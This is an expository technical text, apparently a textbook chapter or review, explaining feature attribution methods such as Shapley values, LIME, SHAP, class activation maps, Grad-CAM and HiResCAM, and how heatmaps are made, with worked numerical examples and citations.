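For the earlier function f = 2·x1 + x2²·x3 at the input (1, 2, 3), replacing each variable in turn with zero gives scores of (2, 12, 12). They add up to 26 instead of 14 because occlusion counts the joint effect of x2 and x3 twice.

The opposite error occurs in the saturated network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), where removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero. Similarly, if a photograph shows two dogs, covering one may leave the score for "dog" unchanged, and occlusion would then give neither dog any credit. To show that the score depends on a dog being visible, occlusion would have to cover both at once.

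### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint project. The players join the project one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the result when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining, so it takes every combination of players into account.

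For a model, the players are the input variables. Let v(S) be the output when the variables in the set S keep their actual values and the others are absent. With zero standing for absence, the three-variable example has six orders:

| Order of joining | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
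| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 14, so the averages do too. In the saturated network, the two inputs can join in either order. The first to join raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input's average is 0.5.

Many orders share the same set of earlier arrivals, and grouping them gives the usual formula for d variables:

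φi = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For x2 in the example, the change is 12 both when S is {x3}, which has weight 1/6, and when S is {x1, x3}, which has weight 1/3. The other two changes are zero, so the weighted total is 2 + 4 = 6. Deng and colleagues point out that occlusion is also a weighted average of these changes, with all the weight on the set that contains every other variable.

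An equal split of joint effects does not suit every purpose. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies d independent variables, each with an average of zero. If any variable is missing, the output averages zero, so only the last variable added changes it. Every variable therefore scores f(x)/d, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

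*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of yes/no variables, an irrelevant variable can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. It counts a variable as relevant if the variable belongs to some minimal rule that explains the prediction. How much the result matters depends on whether the user wants to know about such rules.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the model near one input with a much simpler model. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

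1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros, z1, …, zd, records which parts an altered copy keeps.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen parts missing (for images, greyed out) and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
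4. Fit the linear function g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φd·zd to the outputs by minimising the weighted squared error. The fitted coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of parts with a nonzero score, for example to 10 image patches, because people can't take in hundreds of scores. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, they explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

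The scores depend on how fast the weights fall as more variables are removed. If a fit to the three-variable example uses all eight combinations and halves a copy's weight for each variable removed, the scores are (2, 8, 8). If the weights fall much faster, only the original and the copies missing one variable matter, and the scores approach occlusion's (2, 12, 12). In the saturated network, each input scores 1/3 with halving and nearly zero with a much faster fall. The fitted function also need not reproduce the prediction. With halving, it gives 12.7 for the original three-variable input instead of 14.

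Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear function describes it well there. This second problem shows up in the fitting error, which they suggest reporting to the user.

### SHAP

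Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three older Shapley methods all explain a prediction with a linear function of ones and zeros. They named the Shapley values in this role SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and asked which weights would make a fit like LIME's return them. For a copy that keeps k of the d variables, the answer is

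weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of d. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, so the fitted function has to match the model exactly when all variables are absent and when all are present. This guarantees completeness. Among the remaining copies, the heaviest are those that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With 15 variables, a copy that keeps one variable weighs 1,716 times as much as a copy that keeps seven. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more parts disappear.

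With three variables, all six partial copies have the same weight, 1/3. The copy that keeps only x2 outputs 0, which suggests a score of 0 for x2. The copy that lacks only x2 outputs 2, which leaves 12 of the total of 14 for x2. Because the two estimates have equal weight, the best fit is their average, 6. The same reasoning gives 6 for x3, while for x1 both estimates are 2. The resulting scores are the Shapley values (2, 6, 6).

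An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^d combinations of d variables, which is about a million for 20 variables and more than 10^15 for an image with 50 regions. Programs therefore use a random sample. One approach adds the variables in many random orders and averages each variable's contributions. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits the weighted linear function to a sample of combinations and estimates all the scores together. In their experiments, it needed fewer model runs than sampling orders did for similar accuracy.

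TreeSHAP is a fast, exact method for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to single variables, such as whether income is above 40,000, and ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. When a test uses an absent variable, TreeSHAP in its original form follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. It avoids a separate pass for each combination of variables by keeping a running total for groups of combinations as it moves down the tree. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T·L·D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 1,000 trees with 100 leaves and a depth of 10, that is about ten million steps, however many variables the table has.

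Lundberg and Lee also adapted DeepLIFT into Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a neural network by computing them for small components and combining the results. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that Deep SHAP can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. For x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Deep SHAP would give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 by x3 first.

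### What it means for a variable to be absent

So far, zero has stood for absence. Most models cannot run with a value missing, so every removal method has to put something in its place. A few older methods avoid the problem by training a separate model for each combination of variables, but this is expensive and explains a whole collection of models instead of the original one. Most Shapley methods define v(S) in one of three ways:

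- *Fixed value*: the absent variables take their values from a baseline x′.
- *Independent draws*: the absent variables take values from randomly chosen examples in the data, whatever the values of the variables in S. The output is averaged over many draws.
- *Conditional draws*: the absent variables take only values that go with the known values in S. The output is again an average, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

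Researchers often call independent draws "marginal" or "interventional" and conditional draws "observational", but usage varies. For example, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for draws that follow the causal relations among the variables.

Replacing removed inputs with a fixed value is simple but has the same baseline problem as integrated gradients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero depends on the data encoding. A user can also choose a baseline that makes the explanation more useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age, which the applicant cannot change, gets no credit.

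Methods that use independent draws and those that use conditional draws both compare the prediction with the model's average output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as more intuitive than a comparison with one arbitrary input. But Kumar and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that there may be no real case with the average output. If there is none, nobody would have expected that output.

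A program that uses independent draws can take all the absent values from the same example or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of f = x1·x2, where both variables are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 if the values come from the same example and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), the scores therefore add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

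Correlation also separates independent draws from conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. Two variables are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. For the input (1, 1), the two definitions give:

| | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
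| Output with neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with x2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two definitions differ only in the output they use when x2 alone is known. With conditional draws, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so x2 gets credit for the information it carries. With independent draws, x1 is 0 half of the time. If the variables agreed in only 90% of cases, conditional draws would give 0.3 to x1 and 0.2 to x2. If the variables were unrelated, both definitions would give 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2.

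### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but their general-purpose algorithm approximated these with independent draws, which are easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because SHAP should have been defined with independent draws. They distinguish the numbers fed into a program from the facts those numbers describe. Income and house size may influence each other in the world, but changing one number in the program's input leaves the other unchanged. Measuring a number's effect on the output therefore means changing only that number, which requires independent draws.

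They also tested both definitions on linear models of smartphone sensor data, where they took the correct score to be a variable's coefficient times its difference from its average. Scores from conditional draws differed from this value. But independent draws give exactly this value in any linear model, so the test shows that the definitions give different scores on real data, but not which definition is right.

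Conditional draws are also unreliable when data are sparse. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten variables, but conditional draws also gave credit to the other seven. They computed the averages directly from matching patients in the training data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing a single value leaves only that patient to average over. Whichever variable is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives the ten variables equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the records was enough to cause this. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be. The fault lies more in the estimate than in the definition, but anyone who uses conditional draws has to estimate them somehow.

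Covert and colleagues defend conditional draws, arguing that no other way of removing variables is consistent with the standard rules of probability. They also show that, under certain conditions, the resulting scores measure how much information each variable carries. Their defence is strongest when a user wants to measure that information. If a bank leaves ethnicity out of its model but the model uses postcodes that reveal it, conditional draws can give ethnicity a nonzero score, while independent draws always give it a score of zero.

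Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent and conditional draws a catch-22. Independent draws test the model on inputs that could not occur, and conditional draws give scores that depend on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose f = A·B, where A and B are independent and average zero, and the input is A = 3 and B = 4. The output is 12, and each variable scores 6. Now add C, an exact copy of B, as a third variable. With conditional draws, A scores 8 while B and C score 2 each, although the model has not changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores because one included an extra column.

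Causal knowledge can partly solve this problem. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If C is a known effect of B, it always joins after B and gets nothing. But A then scores 8 and B scores 4, because A joins after B in two of the three remaining orders. The scores return to 6 each only if C must also join after A. Asymmetric values therefore depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead keeps all the orders and uses causal knowledge to define what it means for a variable to be absent. This approach can also separate a variable's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other variables.

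In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that neither definition is wrong, because they serve different purposes, and they test a case of each. Independent draws are "true to the model" and suit a loan applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused the loan. Conditional draws are "true to the data" and suit a biologist who wants to know which genes matter and has no interest in the model itself.

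In the loan case, a model trained on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, predicted which borrowers would default. The test ranked each applicant's variables by score and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This is expected because, in this model, setting a variable to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly the size of its independent-draws score. The test confirms that these scores describe the model, but it gives little indication of what an applicant could do in real life, where changing one circumstance often changes others.

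The biology case used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional draws recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent draws. Independent draws did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For a question about the data, choosing a better model can therefore make conditional draws unnecessary.

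The distinction settles much of the dispute over correlated variables, but neither kind of score is a reliable guide to how to change an input. Kumar and colleagues use the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so any change to x would lower it, though a person might conclude from the positive score that raising x further would help.

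### Unfamiliar inputs

Replacing variables independently often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. In a table of people, for example, it might pair an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three variables, where x3 is always the product of x1 and x2. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, then x3 must be 6, but an independent draw might make it −1. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, but they still affect the scores.

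The example of two variables that are always equal shows what is at stake. Consider three models that agree on every input that can occur, explained at the input (1, 1):

| Model | Scores with independent draws | Scores with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| f = x2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| f = x1·x2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Independent draws give the models different scores only because they run them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The difference is useful to someone who wants to know how a model is built, or how it would behave if the two variables differed, but irrelevant to someone who wants to know how it treats real cases.

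A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between realistic inputs and the mixed inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues report an attack in which researchers built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic for realistic inputs but behaved differently on mixed ones, so the scores made the models look fair.

Images have the same problem. A photograph with a grey square or several grey patches may be unlike any training image, so the target score can drop because the object is hidden or because the grey area is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Shapley values with a black baseline use images that mix black pixels with pixels from the photograph, whereas integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, only darkens the whole photograph.

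Several methods are meant to make the altered inputs more realistic. Some that Covert and colleagues review blur the removed region or fill it with a plausible background from a generative model. Others train the model, or a substitute for it, on inputs with missing parts, so that such inputs resemble its training data. Each of these methods changes what the scores mean. For example, a generative model may restore the object that the user wanted to remove, and a substitute model may differ from the original. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of underlying factors that vary independently. Independent and conditional draws would then have the same distribution, and replacing one factor would not produce an impossible input.

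## How is a heatmap made from attribution scores?

To make a heatmap over a photograph, an analyst has to decide how to group the pixels, which layer of the network to compute the attribution scores at, and how to draw the scores. Each decision can change the heatmap even if the model, the photograph and the prediction stay the same.

### Grouping the pixels

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and hiding a single one rarely changes a classifier's output. Removal methods therefore usually keep or remove whole groups of neighbouring pixels. LIME, for example, uses *superpixels*, patches of similar colour that a segmentation program finds. All pixels in a superpixel share one score, so the crisp outlines in a LIME map come from the segmentation program, not the classifier. If a superpixel contains a dog's ear and part of a fence, the map cannot show which of them mattered.

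Grouping pixels can also change how much credit a part of the image receives. Suppose the output is f = x1·x2·x3, where each pixel equals 1 and the baseline is zero. Each pixel's Shapley value is 1/3, so pixels 2 and 3 together have 2/3. If the analyst treats those two pixels as one region, the only players are pixel 1 and the region, and the region's Shapley value is 1/2.

| Method | Pixels 2 and 3 scored separately, then added | Pixels 2 and 3 scored as one region |
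|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The effect grows with the number of pixels. If the output is the product of 100 pixels, pixel 1 gets 1/100 when all the pixels are separate and 1/2 when the other 99 form one region. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because all pixels move together along the straight line from the baseline, so a region's score is always the sum of its pixels' scores.

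Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, also added up integrated gradients over regions, but they did so because totals over larger areas were more reliable than scores for single pixels. They built functions of two pixels with a sharp peak, where changing either pixel would lower the output steeply. At the peak, integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, because the scores also depend on the function's values far from the peak. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had a mixture of positive and negative pixel scores for "cat", but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

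Their method, XRAI, works as follows:

1. Segment the image six times, from fine to coarse, and widen each segment by five pixels so that it includes the edges around it.
2. Compute integrated gradients with a black baseline and with a white one. A pixel's distances from the two baselines always add up to the same number, so dark pixels no longer lose out.
3. Start with an empty mask and repeatedly add the segment that brings the most attribution per unit of area. The order in which the segments enter is their ranking.

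XRAI ranks segments by density, so a 100-pixel segment with a total score of 0.3 comes before a 400-pixel segment with a total of 0.6, even though the larger segment contributed more.

*RISE* (2018) masks the image with random grids instead of segmenting it. It switches off random cells in a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it slightly and multiplies the image by the result. Over many masks, a pixel's score is roughly the model's average output when that pixel is kept, as Covert and colleagues show. In the three-pixel example, if each pixel is kept independently half of the time, each scores 1/4. A fourth pixel that the model ignores would score 1/8, the average output over all masks, so a positive RISE score does not mean that the model used the pixel. Only differences between scores are informative. The size of the grid cells also limits the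 heatmap's detail, since neighbouring pixels are usually masked together.

Instead of averaging over random masks, a program can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi introduced this approach in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Let mi run from 0, where pixel i stays as it is, to 1, where a replacement such as a blurred version takes its place. The program then minimises

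f(x with m removed) + λ · Σi mi + μ · (roughness of m)

The first term favours masks that destroy the prediction, the second keeps them small and the third keeps them smooth. The result depends on how the user balances λ and μ. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by fixing the mask's area. For each area, the method searches for the smooth mask that keeps the output highest, then reports the smallest area at which the output still exceeds a chosen level. In another variant, a second network learns to predict the mask. That network produces maps almost instantly, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it needs checking too.

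An optimised mask selects a set of pixels but does not divide credit among them. In the earlier example of two dogs, a mask that destroys the "dog" score must cover both dogs, while the smallest mask that preserves the score may show only one dog. For f = x1·x2·x3, removing any one pixel destroys the output, so a deletion mask may mark a single, arbitrarily chosen pixel although all three matter equally.

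### Class activation mapping

Many popular heatmaps are made by scoring the cells of a coarse grid deep inside the network, rather than individual pixels, and stretching the result over the photograph. The grid comes from a convolutional layer. Each filter in the layer produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as fur or a wheel, but the grid is small. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

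Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived such a map for networks with a particular ending. These networks average each feature map Ak over its Z cells, a step known as global average pooling, and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

S = Σk wk · [ (1/Z) Σij Ak(i, j) ]

Swapping the two sums gives the same score as an average over cells:

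S = (1/Z) Σij M(i, j),  with M(i, j) = Σk wk · Ak(i, j)

The grid M is the *class activation map* (CAM). Suppose a network has two 2 by 2 feature maps, one for fur and one for grass, with weights for "dog" of 2 and −1 respectively.

| Cell | Fur | Grass | M = 2·fur − grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 4 | 0 |
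| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The network computes 2·2 − 1·2 = 2, which is also the average of M. On the grid, the map exactly decomposes the class score, apart from any constant the network adds at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well these maps locate objects. On the ImageNet test images, boxes drawn around the highlighted areas had an error rate of 42.9%, against 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A finer grid seemed to help. On the validation images, maps from the original GoogLeNet classifier, which ends in a 7 by 7 grid, had an error rate of 49.3%. Maps from a version they had modified to end in a 14 by 14 grid had an error rate of 43.0%, although that version classified slightly worse.

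### Grad-CAM

A network without the averaging step has no weights wk to read off, so class activation mapping would require changing the network and training it again. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid this by using the average gradient over each feature map as its weight:

αk = (1/Z) Σij ∂f/∂Ak(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σk αk · Ak(i, j) )

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, and it works for any differentiable output, including a word in an image caption. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer as a compromise between meaningful patterns and precise locations. They add the ReLU to show only evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects.

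In the fur and grass example, the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 in every cell of the fur map and −0.25 in every cell of the grass map. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives 2, 1, −1 and 0, each a quarter of the corresponding value in M. This map and M look the same once a program has rescaled them and set negative values to zero.

They can differ greatly when the network uses different parts of a feature map differently. Suppose there is only one feature map and a final layer with a separate weight for each cell, and the weights in the bottom row are zero:

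| Cell | Feature map | Weight | Contribution to the output | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM simply reproduces the feature map. Its brightest cell is one that the network ignores.

### A test with part of the image cut off

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) that this also happens in a realistic classifier. They modified VGG16, a network that ends in several fully connected layers, so that its last convolutional layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Before training it on ImageNet, they permanently set all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the rest of the network to zero. Cells in the remaining five rows still depend on some pixels further down, so only the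 bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights zeroed.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. For the first set, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For the second, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another, then cropped the pictures so that one was mostly in the unused zone.

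They then measured the map's strength, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and divided the strength in the unused zone by the strength over the whole image. On a scale from 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a map with the same value everywhere scores about 49.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
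| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | output when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in output when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern of variation, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | a separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the error to using one weight for a whole feature map. If the network relies on fur in the upper part of the image, the fur map gets a high weight, and the heatmap also highlights fur in the lower part. Choosing the weights without gradients, as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do, does not help. The researchers also prove a version of the result for an untrained network with a single convolutional layer, random weights and the lower half cut off. With more than 20 filters,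 the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black.

The numbers come from a network that the researchers altered on purpose, and not every classifier will show the same error. In ResNets, DenseNets and other networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, every cell of a feature map does have the same weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of such networks.

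### HiResCAM

For other networks, Draelos and Carin propose leaving out the averaging:

H(i, j) = Σk ∂f/∂Ak(i, j) · Ak(i, j)

This is gradient times input, with the feature maps as the input. In the example with one feature map, it gives the column of contributions, 4, 0, 0 and 0. If one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the cell scores add up exactly to the class score minus a constant, because everything after the grid is linear. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG16, the cell scores are not guaranteed to add up this way.

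People may prefer a less faithful map. Draelos and Carin paid online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and better focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. With the same network, Grad-CAM also matched the true outlines of objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the map beyond the places the network used, which can make the map fit a whole dog when the classifier used only the face. In a chest scan, the same spreading made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

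In the test with the cut-off zone, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was unused. The remaining 37% did influence the output, but through cells higher up in the grid.

### Which pixels a cell depends on

Stretching a grid over a photograph assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. In a 7 by 7 grid over 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The pixels that can influence a cell, its *receptive field*, usually cover a much larger area in a deep network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the extreme case of DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals. Its class activation maps show checkerboard patterns even when the object is in one place.

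Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined what individual cells respond to. They changed a photograph in many small steps to push the activations in one cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed most. For a photograph of a bear and the 101-layer network ResNet101, some cells of the 7 by 7 grid depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face, while cells in a shallower network depended on pixels closer to their own positions. These results come from a few example images, and the recorded changes are themselves a kind of attribution, but they are consistent with the size of the receptive fields.

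A stretched map can highlight the wrong part of the image even when every cell score is exact. For example, if a cell in the centre responds to a watermark in the corner, the map highlights the centre.

Several methods try to make the maps finer. Earlier layers have larger grids, such as 56 by 56, but respond to simple edges and textures and give noisier maps. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply maps from early layers by maps from late ones, which keeps fine detail only where the late map also shows evidence for the class. *Region-CAM* (2025) averages a map over superpixels, and *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the map. Sharper boundaries are useful for outlining objects, but they do not show that the classifier used those boundaries. Superpixels, for instance, follow the edges in the photograph regardless of what the classifier does.

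### Drawing the scores

Suppose five regions in a row have the scores 10, 2, 1, 0 and −8. To turn these into colours, a program usually divides them by the largest value, so that the strongest colour stands for 1. The table gives the values it would draw after some common processing steps.

| Processing before rescaling | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
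| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores clipped to between −2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Each score averaged with its neighbours | 1 | 0.72 | 0.17 | −0.39 | −0.67 |

Taking absolute values makes the region that counts most strongly against the class look like the second-best evidence for it. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, makes the same region look irrelevant. Clipping reveals weak scores that a single extreme value would otherwise hide, but here it also makes a score of 2 look the same as a score of 10. Smoothing colours region 4 even though its score is zero.

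The order of the steps also affects the heatmap. Two neighbouring pixels with scores of 5 and −5 cancel if the program smooths first, but form a bright patch if it takes absolute values first. Zhang and Günther take absolute values, then blur and rescale their maps. XRAI adds up signed scores, so a region drops out if its large positive and negative scores cancel.

Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. In the fur and grass example, suppose the weights for "cat" are 0.2 and −0.1. The cat score is then a tenth of the dog score, but the two rescaled maps are identical. *CAPE* (2024) notes more generally that such rescaled maps are not comparable across classes. For the same reason, a map for a prediction with almost no evidence can look as vivid as a map for one with strong evidence.

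The meaning of a colour varies between heatmaps. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, while blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them. On a scale that runs from blue for the lowest score to red for the highest, blue means "no evidence" if the program has removed negative scores and "evidence against" if it has not. A scale with white at zero and different colours for positive and negative scores distinguishes no evidence from evidence against. Scales with abrupt changes of hue create visible borders where the scores change only gradually.

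Some programs show only the highest-ranked parts of the photograph and hide the rest. In an example by Kapishnikov and colleagues, a picture of two goldfinches shows one bird when the top 3% of the image area is visible and both at 10%. A viewer who saw only the smaller selection might conclude that the second bird didn't affect the prediction.

### Maps for vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the photograph into square patches, often 14 by 14 of them, and represent each by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, *attention* updates each token with information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes for each image. Many of these networks add a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers the information for the prediction. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), describes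 several ways to get a map from such a network, including attention weights, relevance propagation and methods like Grad-CAM that use patch tokens in place of the cells of a convolutional grid.

*Attention rollout* multiplies the attention weights through the layers. Each token also carries its own values forward unchanged, so the method averages every layer's attention table A with the identity table I:

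rollout = product over all layers of (A + I)/2

If the class token gives 80% of its attention in one layer to patch 1 and 20% to patch 2, the patches receive 0.4 and 0.1, and the class token keeps 0.5. The formula does not contain the class score, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" are the same. Sarpong and Commey raise the more basic objection that different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction, so attention weights alone do not establish what the prediction depended on. Relevance propagation for transformers starts from the class score, so its maps can differ between classes.

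*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps for networks that detect defects on silicon wafers. Attention rollout on a small vision transformer gave noisy spots that changed with the image and partly followed scratches, though some appeared repeatedly at the wafer's edge. Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks gave blobs in much the same place for most types of defect, with essentially no information about where the defects were. The comparison changed the network along with the method, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

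Locating the evidence for a prediction is at least as hard in a transformer as in a convolutional network. After several layers of attention, the token for one patch can contain information from the entire image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says it is unclear whether positions in a transformer's late layers still correspond to positions in the image.

### Which heatmaps are attributions to input variables?

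Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients score pixels or regions of the input, as does relevance propagation when it continues down to the pixels. A heatmap of these scores is an attribution in the strict sense if it preserves their signs and proportions. XRAI maps are strict attributions to regions, with scores expressed per unit of area. RISE also scores input pixels, but its soft, coarse masks spread each pixel's score over its neighbours. Optimised masks show which pixels are enough to destroy or preserve a prediction, but do not assign each pixel a share of the prediction.

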